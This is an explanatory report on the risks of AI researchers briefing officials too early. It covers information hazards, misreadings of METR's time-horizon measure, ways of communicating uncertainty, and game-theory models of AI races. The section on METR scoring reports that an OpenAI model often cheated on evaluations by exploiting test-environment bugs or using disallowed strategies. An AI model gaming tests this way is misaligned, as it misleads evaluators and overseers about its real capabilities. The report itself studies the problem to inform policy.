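# How AI safety research can do harm when officials are told too early

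## What researchers tell officials, and how that can do harm

Researchers who study advanced AI measure what the systems can do, look for ways they could cause damage, and forecast how fast both will change. Many of them take their results to decision-makers, the people in government who can make, change or block policy and those who advise them. A briefing is any direct communication of this kind, whether a meeting, a memo or testimony. Researchers usually brief decision-makers to prevent harm, but a briefing can lead a government to do something worse than it would have done without it. People in the field have argued since at least 2017 about when to speak and when to wait.

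Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had to choose in early 2026 when to tell officials about a worrying test result, and which officials to tell. Its testers found that a new model, Mythos, could find critical software bugs that normally take the world's best hackers to find, and its leaders came to see the model as a possible national security risk, according to The Straits Times' *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI*. A team with such a result has to decide quickly whether to tell a minister this week on the strength of its own tests, have another group repeat the tests and tell the minister a fortnight later, or tell only the agency that defends government networks for now. Anthropic told officials early. A company official said it briefed senior people across the US government on what Mythos could do in attack and in defence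 before it gave the model to a limited group of firms. NDTV Profit's *White House Works To Give US Agencies Access To Anthropic Mythos AI* names two of the bodies whose staff took part, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

Officials moved quickly after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. On 14 April the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing protections so agencies could begin using the model, and the Treasury was seeking access to look for flaws in its own software. The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic's new 'Mythos' model* reported that three congressional committees had held or requested their own briefings. The Treasury's interest suggests that the warning reached people who could fix flaws,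 and none of this is evidence that Anthropic spoke too soon. But a mistake in the original tests would have reached officials just as quickly.

Teams inside AI companies usually see a dangerous capability first, since they have the model before anyone else. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, test some models with the developers' cooperation, and government institutes such as CAISI run their own tests. Think tanks and advocacy groups more often turn other people's measurements into forecasts and proposals. Any of these groups may reach officials through an invitation from a committee, an official request for written comments, or an email. In 2023 a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, who uses the pen name Orpheus, wrote to congressional technology staffers without an introduction and got dozens of meetings. *Speaking to Congressional staffers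 about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that many of the staffers wanted to see draft legislation. A researcher who comes to report a finding may therefore be asked to propose a law in the same meeting.

### When a briefing is net negative

A piece of research or a briefing is net negative if, counting all its effects, it leaves the world worse off than if the researchers had not done the work or had not disclosed it in that way. The judgement therefore depends on what they would have done instead. For example, a minister who hears about a bug-finding model might order repairs to government systems but also ban the model, which would stop hospitals and power companies from using it to find their own flaws. Briefing her may still be better than permanent silence, because if the researchers had said nothing, nobody would have made the repairs. But it is worse than briefing only the network-defence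 agency, which would have made the same repairs and had no power to ban anything. Whether waiting would have been better depends on what the delay would have revealed and what attackers would have done in the meantime.

Officials may hear about a finding from someone else before the researchers tell them. A configuration error exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files, including drafts about Mythos, according to The News International. Where a leak or a competitor's announcement is likely, a team that keeps quiet does not keep officials ignorant for long, and mainly loses the chance to explain the finding itself.

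Premature disclosure, a narrower charge, means telling decision-makers about a finding before it and its policy implications have had the checks that were feasible and worth the delay. A briefing is not premature for lack of replication if only one company has the model and nobody else can repeat the test. Nor is it premature because the team skipped a three-month review when attackers were already using the technique. But a team that has verified its measurement thoroughly can still brief prematurely if it never asked what a government would be likely to do with the news. The charge depends on what the team could have known and done at the time, not on how the briefing turned out.

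### Errors, misreadings and harmful responses

A briefing can lead to a bad decision in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy. The finding may be wrong, because the test was faulty or a forecaster extrapolated too far from a few data points. It may be right but misunderstood, as when an official hears that a model found flaws in test software and concludes that the model can black out a city. Or the official may understand a correct finding and still respond harmfully, for instance by starting a crash programme to build the same capability before a rival does. Better testing and clearer writing don't prevent a crash programme, and may speed it up.

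Governments can respond very strongly. After an export-control order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic abruptly switched off its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users, according to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), which cites Reuters. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). LB.ua attributes the government's stance to fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would exploit such models, not to any researcher's briefing. It is hard to tell from outside whether the interruption did net harm, because that depends partly on how many attacks the order prevented and how many flaws defenders left open while they had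 no access.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for harm that comes from accurate information. Bostrom (2009), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets false information aside, since many of the ways in which it does damage are obvious. A mistaken finding is therefore not an information hazard, however much harm follows from it. A misunderstood finding can be one, and so can a finding that officials understand and act on badly, because what the researcher passed on was true. (Once an official repeats the misunderstanding to colleagues, what spreads is false and the term no longer fits.)

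Bostrom adds that information does not count as a risk if the harm it enables is justified. For example, police who learn where a criminal is hiding will harm him, but they are right to do so. By the same reasoning, an order that costs an AI company money does not in itself show that the briefing behind it did damage.

He distinguishes six ways hazardous information passes from one person to another. The examples on the right apply them to briefings and are hypothetical.

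| Mode | What creates the risk | Example in a briefing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen | An annex with working attack code |
| Idea | A general idea, even without the details | Word that AI can find flaws in a certain class of equipment |
| Attention | Emphasis on a potent idea or fact that is already public | A published result moved to the top of a minister's agenda |
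| Template | A pattern that others copy | A secret military project held up as the way to organise research |
| Signalling | What a message reveals about its sender | Talk of extinction that makes the speaker look like a crank |
| Evocation | The manner of presentation, such as its vividness | A staged demonstration that frightens more than its content warrants |

Bostrom also sorts hazards by the kind of harm. One category, enemy hazard, covers information that makes an adversary stronger. A country can create this hazard through its own research, since spies and leaks carry results abroad. Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so his scheme can help a team notice a danger but not decide whether to brief officials.

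Attention hazards are easy to overlook because drawing attention to an idea can do harm even when the idea is already public. Bostrom points out that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and does not know which would work best. If experts and governments concentrate their discussion on one weakness, the attacker can skip much of the search. Briefings also direct the attention of officials. Orpheus reckoned that a staffer has about a hundred priorities, and that the meetings mostly served to raise AI risk on that list. A briefing that achieves this can still do harm if the official then responds to the risk in the wrong way. Secrecy does not easily solve the problem, because clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Banning material can also make it more alluring. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*,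 a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### How caution arose and weakened

Such worries once kept much of the field away from concrete policy. In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn reported a "wide consensus" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely, apart from a few robust recommendations. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, but wrote in a personal capacity.

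Flynn argued that nobody knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Ordinary rules of thumb were little help, because he had heard thoughtful people make tentative cases that openness, government regulation and wide attention to the problems of AI might all be bad. Wrong guesses would also be hard to reverse, because policy is path dependent, meaning that early choices narrow later ones. Campaigners who have just won a law will struggle to pass its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. Flynn concluded that researchers should clear up the strategic questions first, while their allies gained the skills and positions to act on the answers.

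Flynn exempted the recommendations that governments fund safety research, commit themselves to the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments. Miles Brundage, one of twelve people Flynn thanked for comments on his drafts, doubted even this and warned that big new projects might leak information and politicise the issue.

A commenter on Flynn's post pointed out that path dependence is also a problem for those who wait. If safety-minded researchers hold back, others, many of them less concerned with rigour or welfare, will propose the early laws and gain the influence that comes from being first. Another commenter doubted that the strategic picture would ever become clear enough to end the wait. These are serious objections, because the case for waiting is much weaker if officials act anyway, and nothing obliged them to wait.

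The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no reason given. It contains a long piece of career advice as well as the case for waiting, so readers can't tell from the label which part Flynn no longer endorses.

Others have explained why they changed course. Luke Muehlhauser, who had also commented on Flynn's drafts, wrote in about 2021 that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from very powerful AI. In April 2023 he wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy* that much had changed since then. Many people had been asking him for such ideas after recent advances. His list, which he also published on the website of his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, included licences for developing the most advanced models and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny,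 that as far as he knew none was detailed enough to implement immediately, and that there were many ways they could do more harm than good.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had mostly done technical research on keeping advanced AI safe, and had addressed technical audiences. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls public communication and policy change the "new top priority". In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI gave several reasons for appealing to policymakers. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and officials had also proved more receptive to talk of extinction; at a Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI had lost most of its hope that technical work would succeed in time, and it described policy as very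 unlikely to work but more likely than the other plans it knew of. One staff member disagreed in a note to the update. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that government science advisers and regulators needed well-grounded technical arguments more than public campaigning.

The older caution persisted in Washington. Before the 2023 meetings, Orpheus consulted ten to twenty people in AI governance, most of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Many found the plan important but confusing, several encouraged it, and one fairly prominent person asked Orpheus not to go. Orpheus went, with the employer's approval. (When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, action tends to happen too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.) Orpheus came away thinking fears of inept newcomers were reasonable but that the field was too dismissive of new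 efforts.

Participants disagree on whether caution weakened because researchers had finished the work that Flynn wanted done first. In the discussion under *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one commenter mostly agreed that they had, and attributed the same view to Muehlhauser. Another thought that officials suddenly wanted suggestions because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the subject prominent. A third observed that the public proposals had hardly become more concrete and that people seemed to be sharing thoughts they already had. Muehlhauser's own caveats fit the second explanation better, since the measures he listed all lack sufficient scrutiny and Flynn had proposed waiting for a clear picture. These are a few personal accounts, mostly from people who welcomed the change, but they suggest that officials' demand for advice grew faster than anyone's knowledge of what to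 advise. Some people who now make recommendations are still uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that some proposals look great at first, but that after tracing their effects through a scenario, it is hard to tell whether they would help or hinder.

A briefing can lead to a worse decision in four main ways. Officials may read more or less into a measurement than it supports. A warning about a powerful capability may persuade a government to race to develop it. An early finding may become a rule that stays in place after the evidence for it no longer holds. Finally, politicians or companies may use a warning for their own purposes, or a warning may appear to have been wrong, so that officials discount the next one.

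## How officials misread findings about AI capabilities

Few officials read the study behind a claim about AI. Most learn of the claim from a summary, a news story or a colleague's memo, all of which have to leave something out. Writers tend to keep the headline figure and drop the conditions attached to it, so an official can end up believing something the researchers never claimed, even if nobody lied.

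The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, shows how this happens. It rates AI systems by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time skilled people need for them. A system has a 50% time horizon of two hours if METR's statistical model predicts a 50% success rate on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Hours are easier to grasp than a benchmark score, which probably helps explain why the measure spread so widely. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls METR's chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research for governments. The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph" in various ways.

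### How METR arrives at a time horizon

For most of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, and falls back on estimates where it has no reliable human time. The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The curve, which METR (2026) sets out in a technical post, is equivalent to:

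p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, since p equals one half when t equals h. The exponent β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

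METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software bugs led to the briefings of early 2026, had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, β would be about 0.85 and the predicted success rate on a one-hour task would be about 91%. A writer could therefore describe the same results as two working days, three hours, or nine successes in ten on hour-long tasks.

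The 16-hour figure is also the least reliable of the three. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

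### What drops out in the retelling

The table follows the Mythos result from the test to an official's desk. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Step | Statement | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The model passed some of 228 self-contained software tasks, which a program could grade | |
| METR's inference | 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55); 80% horizon of about 3 hours | Which tasks it always solved and which it never solved |
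| Summary for officials | "AI can now do 16-hour tasks" | The success rate, the interval, the restriction to software and the warning about long tasks |
| Official's conclusion | "AI can work for two days without supervision, so we need fewer staff" | The difference between human time and AI time, and between a tidy task and a job |

Published retellings contain similar errors. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling, but a system that can handle tasks twice as long is not twice as good in any general sense. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original result, said it was unclear how the rapid gains correspond to real-world impact. Marcus's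 *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) criticized social media posts for applying a finding about software tasks to tasks in general, which the researchers had not done.

Secondhand reports can change even the doubling time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling to the original chart. One of the original study's main authors puts the long-run doubling time at six to seven months. He also writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication; that is a doubling every three and a half months. A reader who sees "seven months" in one memo and "four months" in another may conclude that METR revised its estimate, when the figures describe different periods.

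Expert summaries for governments also have to leave out detail. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the key developments that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a human programmer about half an hour. The claim is carefully limited to some programming tasks, but it gives no success rate for "reliably". A researcher who works with time horizons may take the word to mean 80%, while an official who buys software for hospitals is likely to expect a rate much closer to 100%.

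Sometimes the company that supplied the data removes the evidence for a finding's qualifications before anyone summarises it. METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

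### Opposite policies from the same measurement

An official can also understand a time horizon correctly and still not know what to do about it. Suppose two ministers learn that Mythos succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks. One runs the government's online services and decides the model is useless to her, because she can't publish software that fails half the time. The other is responsible for protecting power stations and decides the country faces an emergency, because an attacker can try again after a failure and needs to succeed only once.

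*Misplaced panic over AI progress*, in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, makes a similar point about businesses. A 50% success rate is transformative when a person checks the output and keeps only the good results, but disastrous when the output goes straight to a customer. The time horizon doesn't show who checks the work or how much harm a failure would do, so a briefing has to include both.

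The second minister may still be too alarmed. If Mythos resembles GPT-5, it fails at many tasks on every attempt, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating those. Self-contained tests also don't show that a model could break into a defended power station. But he is at least right to ask how much harm a success would do in his own field and how easily someone could try again.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the choice of scoring rule alone could have led officials to opposite policies. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR (2026) reported three estimates.

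| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What a hurried reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic, and progress is slowing |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | AI can do almost two weeks of an engineer's work |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | | AI can do more than six weeks of work, and the government must act now |

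The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because METR discarded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model.

METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A memo that gave only one of the three numbers would have left out both this conclusion and the cheating, which METR detected more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. A regulator might reasonably care more about the cheating than about whether Sol's horizon is 11 hours or 71.

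### METR's corrections

In January 2026 one of the study's main authors published a list of its limitations on METR's website (METR, 2026). He stood by the core results, but thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. His list and the questions and answers beside METR's chart together cover most of the errors an official is likely to make.

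A common misreading is to take METR's time horizon for the length of time an AI system can work alone. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Another is to assume that an eight-hour horizon lets AI take over jobs with eight-hour days. METR compares its human testers to new employees or freelance contractors, who lack an experienced worker's knowledge of a project. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

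A model's time horizon in software also does not necessarily carry over to other work. Using the same method, METR found fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. For making coffee in the real world, the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a strong model of 2025, was estimated at about two minutes.

Some work is worth handing to a machine only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time, he adds, so a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. Extending the Mythos curve to 98% would give a horizon of roughly ten minutes, but that figure would be too precise to trust. METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths to measure a 99% horizon.

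METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He therefore saw little point in caring whether a new model beat the previous best by 10% or 20%. He thought the most important results were the pace of the long-run trend and a projection that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month in 2030.

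He was warier of speculation about horizons of months or years, because nobody has defined what tasks that long would include. An AI system with a three-year horizon might need regular feedback from a manager, or it might do the whole job alone, and none of METR's tasks at the time involved repeated exchanges with a person. Forecasts are also very sensitive to how the trend's growth rate changes. In a model by the AI Futures Project, changing a single parameter moves the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

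### How far officials can rely on the trend

METR's researchers have also examined how much the results depend on their own choices. In March 2026 they corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. One of them then tried several defensible variations on Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time. Its horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite and 7 hours 11 minutes when he left out the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks about optimising code. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.)

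In another variation, the researcher changed all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its score had improved. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, which put its 50% point at a longer task length. Most of the reasonable alternatives he tried lowered the estimate for the newest models, though the results generally stayed within METR's wide intervals. An official who receives the interval along with the estimate would have little reason to be surprised by such revisions.

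Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR systematically misjudged human times by as much as individual testers differ from one another. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, which the reanalysis could not test.

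Even if AI time horizons double at a steady rate, AI systems don't necessarily overcome equal amounts of difficulty in equal periods. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *How to game the METR plot* argues that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, and that the original suite had just 14 tasks in this range, far too few to support conclusions about competition between the United States and China.

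Other critics say the tasks are too tidy. In the original study, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tests usually lack. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are long out of date, but newer evidence also shows a gap between test results and real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses similar data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

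Naam is right that an official should not read a benchmark horizon as a description of work inside an AI company. But the same OpenAI data give little reason for complacency, because they show the success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rising from 13% in March to 35% in October. The figures are also OpenAI's internal estimates rather than results from a common test, and success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

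In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Such a result is easy to leave out of a summary because it doesn't fit on the curve.

### What experiments on officials have found

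Most of the experimental evidence on how officials use research comes from other fields. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) studied policymakers, practitioners and researchers in international development. They asked participants what effect they expected a programme to have, showed them the results of studies, and asked again. Participants revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to confidence intervals. An official who neglected the intervals in the same way would treat an estimate of 16 hours with an interval of 8.5 to 55 much like one with an interval of 15 to 17. The experiment only suggests that this may happen with AI. It is also unclear which findings would count as good news, since a stronger model may please an economics ministry and worry a security agency.

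Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, reported more encouraging results from experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but on average did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In another, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

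The mayors' policy was cheap, simple and well tested, and unlike a time horizon, the finding more or less implied what they should do. The Brazilian result is therefore weak evidence of whether officials would respond well to a capability measurement, but it does show that a short explanation of research can change what governments do. That also makes a wrong explanation more dangerous. The mayors' indifference to where a study took place may also be a warning, because officials who don't ask whether a result applies to their own town may not ask whether a software test applies to hospitals.

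In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe a field experiment in which a think tank emailed more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and legislators engaged with both at about the same rate. This is direct evidence about what gets legislators to look at AI, but not about what they understand or how they vote. It suggests that a researcher who leaves out the technical detail will lose little attention, and so will see few immediate signs that anything is missing.

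### Remedies and the evidence for them

Researchers can try to keep the qualifications attached to a finding, or teach officials to ask for them. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, takes the second approach. It recommends that officials check a claim about an AI system in three steps. The official first decides whether the claim concerns something measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or something abstract, such as intelligence. She then states the claim exactly, and finally asks whether the evidence supports it. The brief lists five questions for the last step, including whether the test covers all the relevant cases and whether the results carry over to other settings.

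The main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences, because the test omits fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It gives little support to the claim that the model can reason at graduate level in general.

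The same check would catch the error in the Mythos table. "Mythos can do two days of an engineer's work" is a claim about an abstract ability. METR tested self-contained tasks with clear criteria. Very few would take an engineer two days, and none required working with colleagues. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the model succeeds about half the time on long, well-specified software tasks, though how long is very uncertain. An official could reach this conclusion without using statistics. But Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective, and they report no trial of whether the method improves policymakers' judgements.

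Audit cards put more of the burden of providing context on the evaluator. In *Audit Cards*, Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that every evaluation report state who did the evaluation, what it covered, which methods the evaluators used, how much access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Staufer, Yang and colleagues found that most existing reports omit important parts of this information.

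METR already publishes much of the context officials need to interpret its tests. In its summary of a September 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) disclosed that it worked without payment, had ten business days of access for capability testing, used five tasks, and let Anthropic review and edit the text before both agreed on a final version. METR also said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment, which is roughly whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intended. An official who reads this is unlikely to mistake the test for a safety certificate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

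Staufer and colleagues developed the cards from existing literature, interviews and an analysis of governance rules, not from an experiment on readers. The cards let readers find the missing context, but a busy aide can leave a card out of a memo as easily as a confidence interval. The most important limit would be harder to leave out if it were in the same sentence as the result, though this also needs testing.

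The best evidence is about how people read words for probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, gives these words fixed meanings, so "very likely" means a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities were intended. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when they had those definitions at hand. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and again found that using words and numbers together brought interpretations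 closer to the IPCC's guidelines.

Those participants were members of the public, and the subject was climate change, so the result only suggests that officials would read AI findings better in this form. Still, the change is easy to make. "Reliably completes some half-hour tasks" could become "completes half-hour programming tasks of this kind at least 80% of the time", if that is what the researchers mean. Numbers make a vague word precise, but they don't prevent an unjustified generalisation from software to all work. If officials neglect confidence intervals as Vivalt and Coville's participants did, researchers may have to tell a minister what she should do differently at each end of the interval to get her to notice it.

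## How a warning can persuade governments to race

An official can fully understand a warning and still respond in the way the researcher most feared. Suppose a laboratory tells a defence minister that its newest model can break into the software that runs power grids, and that nobody should build a stronger one until grid operators have better defences. The minister believes the warning but expects a hostile state to build a stronger model anyway, so she asks her intelligence agency how soon it could have one of its own.

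Skeptics of AI risk campaigns often argue that warning people about a dangerous technology also tells them how powerful it could be. They say early warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, persuaded some readers to leave it alone and others to try to build it first. Governments could react in the same two ways, and they could do far more damage than a start-up.

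A briefing can persuade a minister to race only if she didn't already know what the technology could do, since otherwise she would have acted earlier. She must also believe that a rival may get there first, or she could wait. Finally, she needs the means to act, such as a research budget or authority over companies with large data centres. A minister without such means may be just as alarmed, but she can't race.

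### When rivals learn each other's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how information changes a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

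Suppose two countries know each other's capabilities, which differ by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the laggard, or cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The laggard gains nothing by undercutting as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, but any more caution would give the laggard a reason to overtake it.

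Suppose that the countries have capabilities of 9 and 3, that taking full precautions would set either of them back 10 points, and that enmity is 1. The gap of 6 points lets the leader take 60% of full precautions, so the risk of disaster is 40%. With capabilities of 6 and 5, the leader can take only 10% of full precautions, and the risk is 90%.

If each country knows only its own capability, it has to guess how close the other one is. For two competitors, Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a safety level of c/(1 + e), where c is a country's capability divided by the capability it would give up by taking full precautions. A country with 9 points takes 45% of full precautions, and a country with 6 takes 30%. The table compares the results. Its last column averages over all possible pairs when each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20.

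| What each country knows | Risk of disaster at 9 and 3 | Risk of disaster at 6 and 5 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 55% | 70% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 40% | 90% | 42% |

Learning about the rival makes the unequal pair safer and the close pair more dangerous, and in this example the average risk rises. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as an information hazard. The result depends on enmity (e). If e falls to 0.5 and both capabilities are known, the unequal pair becomes completely safe, but the close pair's risk falls only to 80%. Openness can be safer than secrecy when enmity is low and skipping precautions gives a large advantage.

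Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it with a variable called decisiveness, m. If k is a country's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating a rival is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

When m is 0, both countries are equally likely to win the race. As m grows, a small lead becomes enough to win. If the countries with 6 and 5 points take equal precautions, the leader is ahead by 0.1 in the units of the formula. If the other country then cuts its precautions enough to lead by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 47.5% to 52.5% when m is 1, and from about 5% to 95% when m is 30. Many governments that would not risk a catastrophe to gain five percentage points might risk one to gain 90.

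Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same two opposing effects of information as in the table. In the case they plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m exceeds 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind or far ahead outweighs the danger of discovering a close race. The threshold of 6 applies only to one choice of enmity and range of capabilities, and nobody has measured m for AI, so an official can't simply look up whether she is above or below the threshold.

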